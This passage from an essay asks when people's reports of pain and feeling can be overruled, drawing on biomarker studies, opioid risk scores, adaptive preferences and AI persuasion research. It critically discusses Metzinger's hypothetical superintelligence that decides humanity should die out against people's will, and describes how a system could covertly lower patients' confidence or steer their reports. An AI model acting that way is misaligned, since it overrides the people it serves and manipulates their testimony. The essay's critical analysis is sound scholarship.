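*Towards a holistic understanding of pain in the biomarker age*, Woo's reply in the same journal, sums up their reasons. Pain depends heavily on the person and the situation. Different patterns of brain activity can produce the same experience, and one brain region can take part in many different experiences, so activity there may have nothing to do with pain. Brain scanning also has technical limits.

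Woo, who works on biological measures of pain, agrees that none of them can prove or disprove that someone is in pain, but he doesn't think this makes them useless. Words are also only one way of expressing pain, not the pain itself, so doctors may learn more by combining several imperfect measures. A good test could help patients whom doctors tend to disbelieve, some of whom have stopped mentioning their pain because they expect no one to take it seriously. It could also help in drug trials, where patients may report less pain because they expect the drug to work.

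Suppose patients in a trial report much less pain, but a biological test shows that the new painkiller isn't acting on its target. The researchers could reasonably conclude that the drug is not what helped, but not that the patients are still in pain, because expecting relief can bring real relief. The test result would be evidence against a belief about what caused the relief, on which patients have little authority anyway, and would give no reason to doubt their reports of pain.

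### What brain scans can detect

Woo and three colleagues tried to detect spontaneous pain, which comes and goes without anyone applying heat or pressure, according to Suh's *AI Decodes the “Brain Fingerprint” of Chronic Pain*. They scanned two people with chronic pain over more than half a year and built a model for each. AlphaGalileo's *Discovering the “Brain Fingerprints” of Chronic Pain* reports that each person had a unique pattern of brain connections associated with pain, and that the method is not ready for clinical use. Woo notes that a model that worked for one person failed for the other. In a summary of the study, Lee and Woo (2026) hope that doctors will eventually use brain measures alongside information about patients' behaviour and experience.

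These results make it hard to check a patient's report against a standard brain signature of pain. A patient's scan may not match the signature because this patient's pain never does. A model fitted to the patient would be more useful, but building one for spontaneous pain would require many of the patient's own reports, since there is no stimulus to use instead.

*Biological markers and psychosocial factors predict chronic pain conditions* (2025) compared measures from several body systems. The measures meant to predict self-reported pain performed poorly, while those for the underlying medical conditions did well. So a hospital might be able to confirm a patient's disease with a test but still need to ask the patient how much it hurts.

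### A system that reads brain waves

*EEG-based Pain Classification via Sample Selection to Mitigate Subjective Label Bias*, by Euijin Jung, Sung Chan Jun and Jinung An, describes a Korean system that learned from people's subjective pain scores. The system uses EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In June 2026, Neuroscience News' *AI System Successfully Decodes and Tracks Pain via EEG* incorrectly presented it as an objective measure of suffering that does not learn from those scores.

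Researchers recorded EEG from 41 people exposed to warmth, cold, and a thermal grill, whose alternating warm and cool bars can feel burning hot although neither temperature hurts by itself. Participants rated their pain on a number scale, and the researchers trained a model to sort the recordings into 3, 6 or 10 levels of pain. During training, the researchers estimated how reliable each example was and left out those that seemed unreliable or uninformative. The model did significantly better than the models they compared it with, and also worked on a type of stimulus that was not in its training data.

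But the researchers still scored the model against participants' ratings. If a participant rates a stimulus 3 and the model estimates 6, the difference counts as the model's mistake. To count it as the participant's mistake, the researchers would need another way to find out how much the stimulus hurt.

A pain rating may fit the EEG badly because the participant picked the wrong number, or because that participant's brain responds to pain in an unusual way. If the method leaves out both kinds as unreliable, the model may become more consistent partly by ignoring the people it fits worst.

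The system could still catch some reporting mistakes. Suppose a patient enters a 2 but has reported a 7 every other time their EEG looked like this. The hospital would have a good reason to ask again, and the patient might reply that they had misread the form. Although the EEG would have prompted the question, the patient's other reports would justify the correction. If the patient instead thought about it and sincerely repeated the 2, nothing in this study would show that they were wrong.

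*Pain Classification using Evoked EEG Induced by Thermal Grill Illusion* (2023), an earlier conference paper from one of the same institutes, reports a model that could tell which of two stimuli a person was feeling 71–74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The model distinguished the grill from cold slightly better than from warmth, but only among people who experienced the illusion and felt the grill as hotter than plain warmth. This suggests that EEG carries some information about what people feel as well as what is touching their skin. But a system that is wrong more than a quarter of the time is a poor reason to tell a patient that they are not in pain.

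Other researchers have avoided ratings. *EEG-Based Acute Pain Classification* (2025) trained models to distinguish weaker from stronger laser pulses, using the recorded strength of each pulse. It argues that attention, anxiety and the wish to make a good impression all affect ratings, and that one person may rate two identical pulses very differently.

Attention and anxiety can change how much a pulse hurts. If a frightened volunteer says that the second of two identical pulses was worse, they may well be right, yet a model scored against the stimulus would be marked correct for treating the pulses as the same. On a thermal grill, a model that had learned only to recognise temperature could miss the burning pain entirely. Researchers who use the stimulus as their standard avoid the faults of self-report, but they are no longer measuring pain.

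### People who cannot report

Jung and colleagues hope their method will help patients who can't communicate. Infants, sedated patients and people with advanced dementia may be unable to give any report. IASP points out that words are only one way of expressing pain, and that being unable to communicate doesn't rule it out. For these patients, an instrument would replace the guesses of nurses, doctors and relatives rather than a first-person report, and those guesses may be much easier to improve on.

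Instruments are also hardest to check on patients who can't rate their own pain. All the participants in the Korean study could. *Zero-shot multimodal pain estimation via synthetic pain simulation and domain-invariant learning* explains why researchers have so little data on patients who can't. Newborns can't consent to a study, people with severe dementia may not understand what they are agreeing to, and hurting either group just to train an AI would be hard to defend. Some systems have scored above 90% on standard collections of pain recordings, but one of these collections has 200 videos of only 25 people and another covers 87 people. In 2025, *Expert consensus on feasibility and application of automatic pain assessment in routine clinical use* called the performance of such systems uncertain in patients with neurological or cognitive impairments.

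The PainChek app combines a scan for small facial movements with a checklist. *The Need for Continued Investment in Digital Pain Assessment* (Nirode, 2026) cites a criticism from MIT Technology Review that the app still relies on subjective reports of pain. The app would also be of little use with a patient whose face is paralyzed by a muscle-blocking drug.

Someone who can't report their experience can't act as the authority on it at that moment. Their pain matters just as much, and the hospital can still look for whatever comes closest to their own testimony.

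| Patient | What comes closest to a report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sedated adult | What they asked for beforehand and what they say afterwards | Sedatives can erase memories, so remembering no pain doesn't show there was none. |
| Person with advanced dementia | Their earlier reports, and what relatives know about how they show pain | The disease may have changed both the feeling and the way they express it. |
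| Infant | Crying, grimacing and pulling away, read in the light of what older people say hurts | The infant has never given a report that anyone could compare with these signs. |

A hospital could perhaps fit an instrument to the pain reports of someone in the early stages of dementia, while that person can still give them. This would be better than relying on other people's data, although the instrument might become less accurate as the disease progressed.

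The hospital should also treat high and low readings differently. Suppose adults say that a procedure is agonising, but an infant undergoing it gets a low pain reading. If nobody has been able to test the instrument properly on infants, the reading is weak evidence against what the adults say, and the hospital shouldn't withhold pain relief because of it. A high reading during a procedure that adults find painless is a better reason to act, since the infant can't complain if the reading is ignored. Painkillers carry risks too, so a high reading alone shouldn't decide whether to give them, but the hospital should need less evidence to start looking for pain than to stop looking.

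### A risk score that changes whom doctors believe

As Nirode mentions, some patients who can speak understate their pain because they fear seeming to want drugs. In the United States, a number in a patient's records can raise that suspicion before the patient speaks.

NarxCare, a commercial program that analyses state records of prescriptions for controlled drugs, calculates an overdose risk score from 0 to 999. According to *Exploration of Overdose Risk Score and Postoperative Complications and Health Care Use*, the score depends on a patient's use of opioids, sedatives and stimulants, including the doses, any overlap between prescriptions, and how many clinicians and pharmacies supplied them. It does not measure pain. Kabella, Apollonio and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024*, report that 52 of the 54 American prescription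 monitoring programmes have adopted NarxCare, though other researchers count statewide integration in only a little over 20 states.

*Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (Pozzi, 2023) discusses Kathryn, whom a hospital discharged in July 2020 while she was still unwell. Her doctor told her she didn't seem to realise how high some of her risk scores were. Pharmacies then refused to serve her. Kathryn knew she had never misused drugs, but she could not overturn the score by saying so.

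Pozzi argues that doctors treat a patient's opioid risk score as a sign of whether to believe the patient. Pozzi considers this a testimonial injustice, which means giving someone's word too little credit because of prejudice. Doctors don't have to believe everything patients tell them, but in Pozzi's view a score based on correlations across a population is not a good enough reason to disbelieve a particular person. In *Automated opioid risk scores* (2023), Pozzi adds that innocent facts can make people look suspicious. Patients in the countryside may travel a long way to a pharmacy, and patients with serious illnesses often see several specialists.

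NarxCare's maker says the scores are meant to aid medical decisions and nobody should refuse medication because of a score alone. But Oliva's *Dosing Discrimination* (2022) explains that most states require doctors to consult the prescription data, and that federal drug agents use the same data to decide which prescribers to investigate. A doctor who believes a patient with a high score may therefore be taking a personal risk.

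Burns, in *The epistemic virtues of harnessing rigorous machine learning systems in ethically-sensitive domains*, replies that nearly all of Pozzi's criticisms apply to human doctors too. Doctors also disbelieve people because of their sex or race, and nobody can inspect a doctor's judgement. A well-designed model that anyone could examine might reduce this injustice, although Burns accepts that current scores may not meet that standard. Pozzi took up this objection in *Further remarks on testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (2023). Pozzi's original paper had already given part of an answer by pointing out that a patient turned away by one prejudiced doctor may find a fairer one, whereas every doctor the patient visits sees the score.

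Hummel (2026), in *Privilege Under Review*, thinks the charge of injustice needs more evidence. Doctors might give the score too much weight only because people tend to trust machines, which is a mistake but not a prejudice against the patient. They might also be right to discount what a patient says, if the score is more accurate. Hummel wants researchers to find out why doctors disbelieve patients, and whether the score or the patient is right more often.

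Hummel seems right that Kathryn's case doesn't establish prejudice. But even without prejudice, Kathryn could have been badly treated if her doctor overruled her because of a score that nobody had shown to be accurate. Kabella and colleagues mention a 2016 study, sponsored by NarxCare's current owner, that found the scores effective at identifying people at risk of a fatal overdose, but it covered only accidental overdose deaths in Ohio. Independent evidence is scarce. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care* cites one study that compared a score of this type with a World Health Organization questionnaire on drug use and found only fair agreement.

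In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring and the need for transparent AI regulation* (2026), Wang, Stofer and colleagues tried to rebuild the overdose score from technical documents the company released in 2023. The company had trained its model on more than 5,000 people who died of accidental overdoses and 500,000 other patients. It reported a precision of 0.75, meaning that three-quarters of the people the model flagged were cases. Wang and colleagues trained their versions on California's prescription records and on a large set of insurance claims, and got precisions between 0.01 and 0.32, which means that at least two-thirds of the flags were false alarms.

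This doesn't show that NarxCare is wrong that often, because the rebuilt models predicted other outcomes, such as whether patients received medication for opioid addiction, and the original may use steps that the company has not disclosed. But we should expect low precision when a score predicts something rare. Suppose 1 patient in 100 will misuse opioids, and a score flags 80% of those patients and only 5% of the rest. Among 10,000 patients, it will flag 80 who will misuse opioids and 495 who won't. Its precision is about 0.14, so a doctor who disbelieved every flagged patient would be wrong about six in seven of them.

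Even a perfectly accurate score would not have measured how much pain Kathryn was in. Whether she had misused drugs was a fact about her behaviour, and good enough records might have outranked her word on it. But people can be at high risk of an overdose and in agony at the same time. The risk bears somewhat on honesty, since a person who wants opioids has a motive to exaggerate, but people in severe pain want opioids too. A prediction that a patient might misuse a drug is a reason to offer a safer painkiller or smaller supplies, and very little reason to lower the estimate of the patient's pain.

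## When could a system rightly conclude that people are wrong about their experience?

A system might doubt one patient's rating, but it might also conclude that nearly everyone is wrong about how good their life feels. Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, offers a thought experiment of this kind, which he says is not a prediction. He imagines a superintelligence that fully respects the values its makers gave it. People accept that it knows more than they do and reasons better about ethics. It studies them and argues roughly like this:

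1. Conscious creatures on Earth suffer, and fail to get what they want, far more often than they could ever discover for themselves.
2. Hardly any of them achieve even a neutral balance of good and bad experience over their lives.
3. Suffering isn't just happiness in reverse. It brings an urgent need for change and a feeling of losing control, so preventing it matters more than creating joy.
4. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
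5. So it is in the interest of all future self-conscious beings on this planet never to exist.

People can't accept this, Metzinger suggests, because of "existence bias": evolution has made them do almost anything to stay alive, whether or not it is good for them. The superintelligence would therefore want humanity to die out peacefully by having no more children. (Anti-natalists, who think it is bad to bring people into existence, don't generally want to kill anyone.)

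Lukas Gloor of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to reduce future suffering, thinks the idea of existence bias has some merit. But in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, he argues that the outcome depends on how the makers told the machine to work out people's values. If it inferred them from people's choices, it could never find a bias, because whatever people chose would count as what they valued. If it asked what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent, it would need a way to resolve each person's inconsistencies. There are many ways to do this and the makers would have to pick one, so the machine's conclusion would partly depend on their choice. Gloor also objects that looking only at suffering and happiness ignores people's goals and what gives their lives meaning.

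The argument mixes claims about experience with claims about what to do, and people have much more authority over some of these than others.

| Claim | What people's reports can settle |
|---|---|
| People suffer very often. | A good deal, especially if people report feelings as they have them. |
| Most lives contain more bad experience than good. | Only part of it, since someone must also decide where zero is and how to add feelings up. |
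| Suffering is more urgent than joy. | Whether it feels more urgent, but not whether it matters more. |
| It would be better if nobody existed. | Very little. This is a judgement about value. |

Existence bias, as Metzinger defines it, also biases what people do. Someone who would do anything to stay alive could still be right about how much each day hurts. To discredit reports of feeling, the superintelligence would need to show that something distorts them too. Metzinger says evolution built self-deception into nervous systems, but he doesn't explain how it would hide a pain from the person who has it.

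Conversely, people can feel happy and still not want to go on living. *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?* (Marsh, 2019) cites a survey of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. Most of them said they were happy, yet 58% did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped.

### Contentment in bad conditions

A more familiar reason to distrust people who say they are content is that they may have got used to very little. Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016), calls preferences "adaptive" when people adjust what they want to what they can get. His model is the fox in the fable, who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If all that matters is satisfying wants, keeping the grapes from the fox does no harm, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them.

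The fox is wrong about the grapes, which he has never tasted. He is also nearly starving in La Fontaine's version of the fable, which Elster quotes, and nothing in it suggests that he is wrong about his hunger.

The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. In a passage that Ingrid Robeyns quotes in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Sen says that someone who is hungry, ill and homeless may still score high on happiness after learning to "take pleasure in small mercies". The pleasure in this example is real, but Sen argues that pleasure is a poor measure of how well someone's life is going. A person can agree with him without doubting anyone's report of how they feel.

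Sen argued in 2002 that disadvantaged people often fail to notice and report illness, according to *'In general, how do you feel today?'*. Evidence from India supports this. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* reports that wealthier Indians report more illness than poorer ones, although life expectancy and mortality figures suggest that wealthier Indians are healthier. In *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, Onur and Velamuri (2018) compared people's statements with their own diagnostic test results and found that the statements greatly understated how common high blood pressure and lung disease were. But high blood pressure often has no symptoms, so a person can have it and still be right that they feel perfectly well.

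Nussbaum's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* opens with a harder case, from a story by Rabindranath Tagore. The narrator recalls a doctor who was upset by the filthy women's quarters in her household. She says he was right about the dirt but wrong to think it caused the women constant pain, because neglect doesn't hurt people who think little of themselves. Then she adds that it rarely *occurred* to her that there was pain in it, which leaves open whether she felt no pain or felt it and paid it no attention.

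Suppose a patient who has always been poor says that a dirty, badly run ward is "fine". This could mean at least three things:

- She feels little distress. Her report is correct, and the hospital should still clean the ward.
- She is in considerable pain, and by "fine" she means "no worse than I expected". She knows how she feels, but a system that took "fine" to mean "not in pain" would misunderstand her.
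- She is in pain and sincerely thinks that she isn't. Only in this case is she wrong about her experience.

The hospital could start by asking the patient narrower questions, such as whether anything hurts now and whether pain kept her awake. If she says her back has hurt all night, she was using a low standard. The hospital could also move her to a better ward for a week and ask the same questions there, so it wouldn't have to rely on her memory of the old ward.

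Outsiders can easily see adaptation where there is none. According to Robeyns, the philosopher Serene Khader warns that they may blame someone's psychology for what is really a lack of options, miss a sensible trade-off, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture. David Clark reviewed the evidence from poor countries and found only limited support for the idea that adaptation is widespread. Khader recommends that aid workers who suspect adaptation talk to the people concerned, find out how the preference affects them, and look for a way forward together.

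Adaptation is therefore a good reason not to treat contentment as proof that people have what they need, but a much weaker reason to think they are mistaken about how they feel.

### The case for believing people

Begon (2018) describes a dilemma in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*. Distrusting people whom others already ignore does them an injustice, but taking their reports of contentment at face value may leave other injustices in place.

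Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, illustrates the danger of distrust with a scene from the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered Dickie Greenleaf, whom she had hoped to marry. Dickie's father tells her that there is "female intuition, and then there are facts". Marge is right about Ripley, so the father's prejudice wrongs her and keeps him from learning the truth. Fricker adds that he probably means well and thinks he is helping an upset young woman see things objectively. A benevolent hospital system could dismiss a frightened patient's accurate report in the same way.

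Metzinger's superintelligence may not be guilty of this. Fricker's definition requires prejudice, and the superintelligence distrusts everyone because of what it takes to be good evidence. Petruzella draws a test from Fricker for how people treat AI testimony, and it is useful here too. The test is whether the credit a speaker gets depends on the speaker's category or on the features of what they say. A system would fail if it dismissed every cheerful report because the speaker was a product of evolution, but it might pass if it could show which reports the bias affects, and by how much.

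The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes thinks that people often commit testimonial injustice against disabled people who say they value being disabled. Marsh agrees, but thinks that some other claims about disability carry less authority. He imagines Anita, who is deaf. She knows whether she is happy and whether she likes being deaf. But if she has never been able to hear, she can't know from her own experience that she would have been no happier as a hearing person. Hearing people who feel sure they would be less happy if they were deaf have the same problem.

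Laurence Thomas argued more broadly for what he called moral deference, the view that outsiders should defer to members of oppressed groups about what their lives are like, because living that life shapes a person's emotions in ways that outsiders can't reproduce by imagining it. Sodoma (2024), in *Testimony of Oppression and the Limits of Empathy*, asks whether outsiders should simply defer or try to understand for themselves. In her example, Alice tells two friends, Ben and Carl, that a stranger's remark about her dress was sexist, and neither can see why. Ben imagines being in her position, begins to feel angry, and works out what was wrong with the remark. He can now explain it to others and recognise similar cases. Carl tries too, but imagines feeling flattered, and ends up less willing to believe her than if he hadn't tried.

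Sodoma concludes that people should try to understand what they hear but should not have to understand it before accepting it. That advice matters even more for a system without feelings, which can't do what Ben did. If it can't find a reason for a patient to dread a painless scan, it has learned very little about whether the patient feels dread. The case for deference is also simpler in the hospital, because the patient is only saying how something feels, while Alice is judging a remark against a whole pattern of how men treat women.

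Believing someone and acting on what they say are different kinds of deference. In *Why You Ought to Defer*, Pearlman and Williams argue that people have a duty to do both when members of marginalised groups describe their experience, though other considerations can override that duty. Someone who isn't convinced may still have to act on the testimony, as an experimenter must when a subject uses the veto in the Nuremberg Code.

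Other philosophers think deference has drawbacks. Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò argues in The Philosopher that it tends to hand control to a group's most advantaged members, which he calls "elite capture". For example, a system that consulted a patients' committee would hear mainly from patients well enough to attend. This is a good objection to letting a few people speak for everyone, but not to believing each patient about their own pain. Tilton and Toole worry that people who habitually defer never develop their own understanding, but this matters less for a machine that couldn't develop that understanding anyway.

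### Registering what someone has said

A system must register what a person said before it can properly weigh the report, and language models have had trouble with this. In November 2025, Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues published the results of testing 24 models on KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions. Some questions had the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", to which the answer is yes whether or not X is true. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), the newer models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one. For someone else's belief, as in "Mary believes that X", the drop was only 1.6%.

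In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*, Zou gives the example of a user who says they believe people use only 10% of their brains. The model is asked what the user believes, and it explains that the claim is a myth.

The models in the study included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which are now several generations old. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested ten more recent or comparable open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and varied the verb. The accuracy gap between true and false beliefs was 28 percentage points for "I believe", 50 for "I vaguely remember", and slightly reversed for "I seriously doubt". The models often answered a different question, whether X was true. When they checked the facts in their written reasoning, they got 25.1% of the false-belief questions right, compared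 with 75.8% when they didn't. Telling them not to check the facts raised their accuracy on false beliefs from 48.3% to 80.7% for a group of common phrases such as "I think". So the models could mostly do the task when the instructions made it clear. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models.

Both studies tested beliefs about facts, such as how much of the brain people use, rather than reports of feelings. A similar confusion in the hospital would still be harmful. If a patient says "I feel sick, and I'm sure it's the new drug", a system might establish that the drug is not the cause, correct the patient, and never record that they feel sick.

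### Conditions for overruling a report

People are sometimes wrong about their experience, so a system shouldn't have to accept every report. The cases so far suggest four conditions that it should meet before overruling one:

- **A known distortion.** The system can say what went wrong, and has evidence that this affects reports of this kind in these circumstances. It isn't enough that the report is surprising.
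- **Support from other reports.** Either the same person's other reports or those of people free of the distortion point the other way. Instruments can help, but they get their meaning from reports too.
- **Informed acceptance.** The person agrees with the correction once they have seen the evidence and had a chance to dispute it.
- **Reversible action.** If the system acts on its conclusion, the person can still undo the result.

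The case of people who say that their whole desk looks sharp at once meets all four conditions. Their eye movements probably explain the mistake, their own later reports correct it, most of them accept the correction, and nobody has to do anything irreversible about it. A high NarxCare score fails the first condition because it doesn't identify anything that distorts a patient's reports of pain.

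A system may not always need a person's informed acceptance to conclude that they are wrong about their experience. A known distortion and strong support from other reports may sometimes be enough. In Schwitzgebel's example, botanists could reasonably correct an island's only visitor about its flowers over strenuous objections, and a stubborn person can be wrong about their experience too. The system should still need acceptance before it acts against what someone says about their own feelings, because nobody else can check those feelings directly. Acceptance may also be too easy to get. A sufficiently persuasive system might win agreement to almost anything, even if it used argument alone, "without trickery", as Gloor imagines.

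Requiring reversibility may be less strict than it seems when waiting is dangerous. If a patient with a burst appendix insists that they feel fine, doctors can still urge surgery because of the appendix, without claiming to know that the patient is in pain.

Metzinger's superintelligence largely fails to meet these conditions. First, it can't point to a clear distortion of the right kind. Existence bias concerns the will to live. People adapt to hardship, but adaptation may change the feeling itself rather than the report of it. Marsh points out that the psychology used to explain away disabled people's happiness would also cast doubt on everyone else's. By his figure, about 80% of people have an optimism bias. That is a reason for some humility about whether one's life is going well, but a bias in judging a whole life need not affect a report of how one feels now.

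Other reports could in principle support the superintelligence. It would have a serious case if people rated most of their moments as bad while insisting that their lives were happy. Metzinger says only that people could not discover the extent of their suffering *themselves*, so perhaps a machine could show it to them, as the playing card shows them the limits of their vision. But if the bias also corrupts the momentary ratings, the superintelligence has no reliable reports for interpreting its brain scans. Metzinger concedes that the premise about hidden suffering might be false.

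He also predicts that people would reject the conclusion and go to war with the machine. He could attribute this reaction to existence bias, but people would react the same way if the machine were wrong, so their refusal is hardly evidence for the bias.

Extinction is irreversible. People could end a halt to births in its first few decades, but not after the last fertile generation had grown old. Metzinger also describes a Scenario 2, in which the AI helps people change their brains so that their lives contain more good than bad. Gloor prefers this because people with very different values could support it. Volunteers could try small changes first, say whether they felt better, and change back if they didn't. Even a superintelligence that was right about how much people suffer would have reason to try this before concluding that nobody should exist.

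## How easily can a persuasive system change what people report?

If a patient agrees that they misjudged their own nausea, their agreement is good evidence only if the system didn't simply talk them into it. A system can also change what patients report without arguing with them. Suppose patients on the first treatment rate their nausea 7 on average, and the average falls to 4 after the hospital system changes how it deals with them. This could happen in at least four ways.

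| What the system changes | How it might happen | Does each report still depend on the feeling? |
|---|---|---|
| The experience | The system reassures patients that the nausea will pass. They relax and feel less sick. | Yes, and the lower ratings are correct. |
| Only the report | The system shows patients its own estimate of 4. They write 4 but feel as sick as before. | No, if they would have written 4 however they felt. |
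| The words or the scale | The system changes the label on 10 from "very sick" to "the worst nausea imaginable". | Yes, but a 4 no longer means what it did. |
| Whom it asks, and when | The system sends the form in the evening, when the morning dose has worn off. | Yes, but nobody reports the worst hours. |

Changing only the report is the usual way to break state dependence, partly or completely. If the displayed estimate pulls everyone's answer down by 3 points, sicker patients still give higher numbers. If everyone copies the estimate, the ratings carry no information about how anyone feels. A new scale could have the same effect if it were so coarse that every patient ticked the same box.

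Reports can also mislead when state dependence is intact. Suppose a patient's nausea is 8 for three hours after each daily dose and 2 for the other thirteen hours they are awake. Their average is about 3.1, but if they fill in a form every evening, they will always report a 2. Each answer is honest and accurate, so checking the answers individually wouldn't reveal the problem.

Reassurance is different, because it may really make patients less sick, and nurses use it every day. Patients might object to how a system changed their feelings, but the ratings would be true. (Why a system might be drawn to change reports is the subject of the next section.)

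### Telling people how they feel

Hollis and colleagues (2018), in *On Being Told How We Feel*, tested what happens when a device interprets people's emotions for them. They showed 64 people readings of their own skin conductance, which rises with sweating. The device presented the readings as a sign of being "alert and engaged" or "stressed", or gave no interpretation. Dritsa and Houben (2025) report in *The Data-Expectation Gap* that the "stressed" label increased people's stress and the "alert and engaged" label reduced it.

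Participants described how they had tried to test the system, but they still deferred to it. Some overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had privileged information about their emotions, although philosophers usually credit people themselves with privileged access to their own minds.

The machine had no such access. *Passive Measurement of Autonomic Arousal in Real-World Settings* (2025) points out that excitement produces bodily changes much like those of stress. *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a study of a chatbot that uses wearable sensors, adds that bodily and emotional signs of stress correspond only weakly. The same readings fitted either label, so participants could not have caught a wrong label by studying the readings more closely.

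It is hard to tell whether the labels changed people's feelings or only their reports. Let e be a patient's nausea, p the estimate the system displays, and a the fraction of the way that the patient's answer moves from the feeling towards the estimate. The rating is then

r = (1 − a)e + ap

If the nausea is 7, the display shows 4 and a is 0.5, the patient writes 5.5. But perhaps seeing the 4 eases the nausea itself to 5.5, and the patient reports this correctly. The hospital would receive the same number either way.

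Effects on behaviour can help to separate changes in what people feel from changes in what they report. In 2013 Diana MacLean and colleagues gave drivers a bracelet with a butterfly whose wings flapped faster when the driver was stressed. According to *Wearable Computing for Health and Fitness* (2015), the drivers drove more safely, but seeing their own stress could make them feel more stressed. The bracelet therefore affected more than their answers to questions. Dritsa and Houben mention an experiment in which false feedback of a slow heart rate reduced people's anxiety during a stressful task. In another, people found a system's assessments of their mood plausible even though they were random. So feedback probably changes some feelings, but people also accept descriptions that have nothing to do with how they feel.

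### Apps that predict moods

Some apps that track menstrual cycles also predict moods and symptoms. For *It became a self-fulfilling prophecy*, Zhou, Karaturhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 women who had used these apps. The researchers also recorded their own moods and symptoms in such apps for eight weeks. One woman compared the predictions to a horoscope. When the app showed that she was ovulating, she expected to feel worse and worse for two weeks, and thought this expectation could affect her.

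Only two of the women doubted the app when it made a wrong prediction, while others tended to question themselves. One felt sluggish and sad on a day when the app suggested she should feel wonderful, and wondered whether she was in a depressive phase. Zhou and colleagues say it is hard to know whether such experiences are real bodily ones or illusions produced by the predictions.

The apps also influence the words people use. Flo, for example, offers a list of moods and symptoms to log, so a user may pick the nearest item instead of describing what she feels. One woman edited the dates of her past periods until her app's predictions fitted her mood, sometimes telling herself that a long bleed had been spotting. She trusted her mood over the app, but the app was then making its predictions from false dates.

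This was a small study with no comparison group, and the effect may not require AI. One woman avoided the predictions because, when she tracked her cycle with pen and paper, knowing where she was in it had already given her ideas about how she "should" feel. But an app can give such reminders much more often. Another woman said she had always noticed physical pain for herself, but the app had made her more aware of mental symptoms. That fits the evidence that people know intense sensations better than faint moods, and suggests that faint moods are also easier to influence.

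### People who are sure of their feelings

Dritsa and Houben found much more resistance when they gave 16 people a fitness tracker for three weeks and then interviewed them. Fourteen said they ignored mismatches between the data and their experience because they trusted their own feelings. One said that after a bad night, no watch would persuade them they had slept well.

A few people did change their minds. One was satisfied with their sleep until they saw a poor score, then felt they had slept badly and was demotivated for the day. The same person once calmed down after seeing a normal heart rate. But four people felt worse when the device gave them a good score when they felt bad, mostly because the score didn't reflect how tired and frustrated they were.

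Dritsa and Houben suggest that certainty may explain why positive feedback didn't help these people as it had helped participants in the skin conductance experiment. That seems plausible, because someone who has lain awake half the night has plenty of evidence of how they slept, while someone in a laboratory may have only a vague sense of how stressed they are. Still, most of the 16 interviewees came from one university, and the interviewers asked about imagined cases as well as real ones.

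One participant began to trust the sleep tracker's data because it often matched how they felt, and when it later disagreed with them, they doubted themselves. The tracker's obvious mistakes may have kept the other participants from doing the same. If the hospital system had been right about a patient's nausea every day for two months, the patient might well defer to it the next day. Deferring might even be sensible, but the patient's rating would then only repeat the system's own estimate.

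A system may also be able to make people less certain of what they report. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, and found no evidence that AI could strengthen it. If AI could also reduce patients' confidence in their own feelings, a system wouldn't have to convince them that they felt well. It could make them unsure and then show them a measurement indicating that they were well, which they might accept over their own judgment.

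### Changing opinions

Most research on AI persuasion is about opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and prepared in advance. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 0–100 scale, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by about 21p, and professional fundraisers by about 7p.

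AI seems to have won by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When limited to human speed and length, AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and people mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

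Persuasion might work less well on feelings. A debater can tell people new facts about a policy, but a patient with severe nausea already has the most important evidence about it. The system could still tell the patient what the monitors show, how earlier patients rated the same dose, and what a 7 on the rating scale is supposed to mean. This evidence is less direct than the nausea itself, but it might change the number the patient writes down.

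*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on moral dilemmas in which reasons also mattered. Participants heard answers that went against common moral views, either from a group of people or from what they believed was an AI but was actually a person secretly playing recordings in a robotic voice. When the supposed AI justified its answers in a sentence or two, it influenced participants about as much as the group did, but it had less influence when it gave only an answer.

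Covert persuasion seems much weaker than open argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Others used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to have such a conversation.

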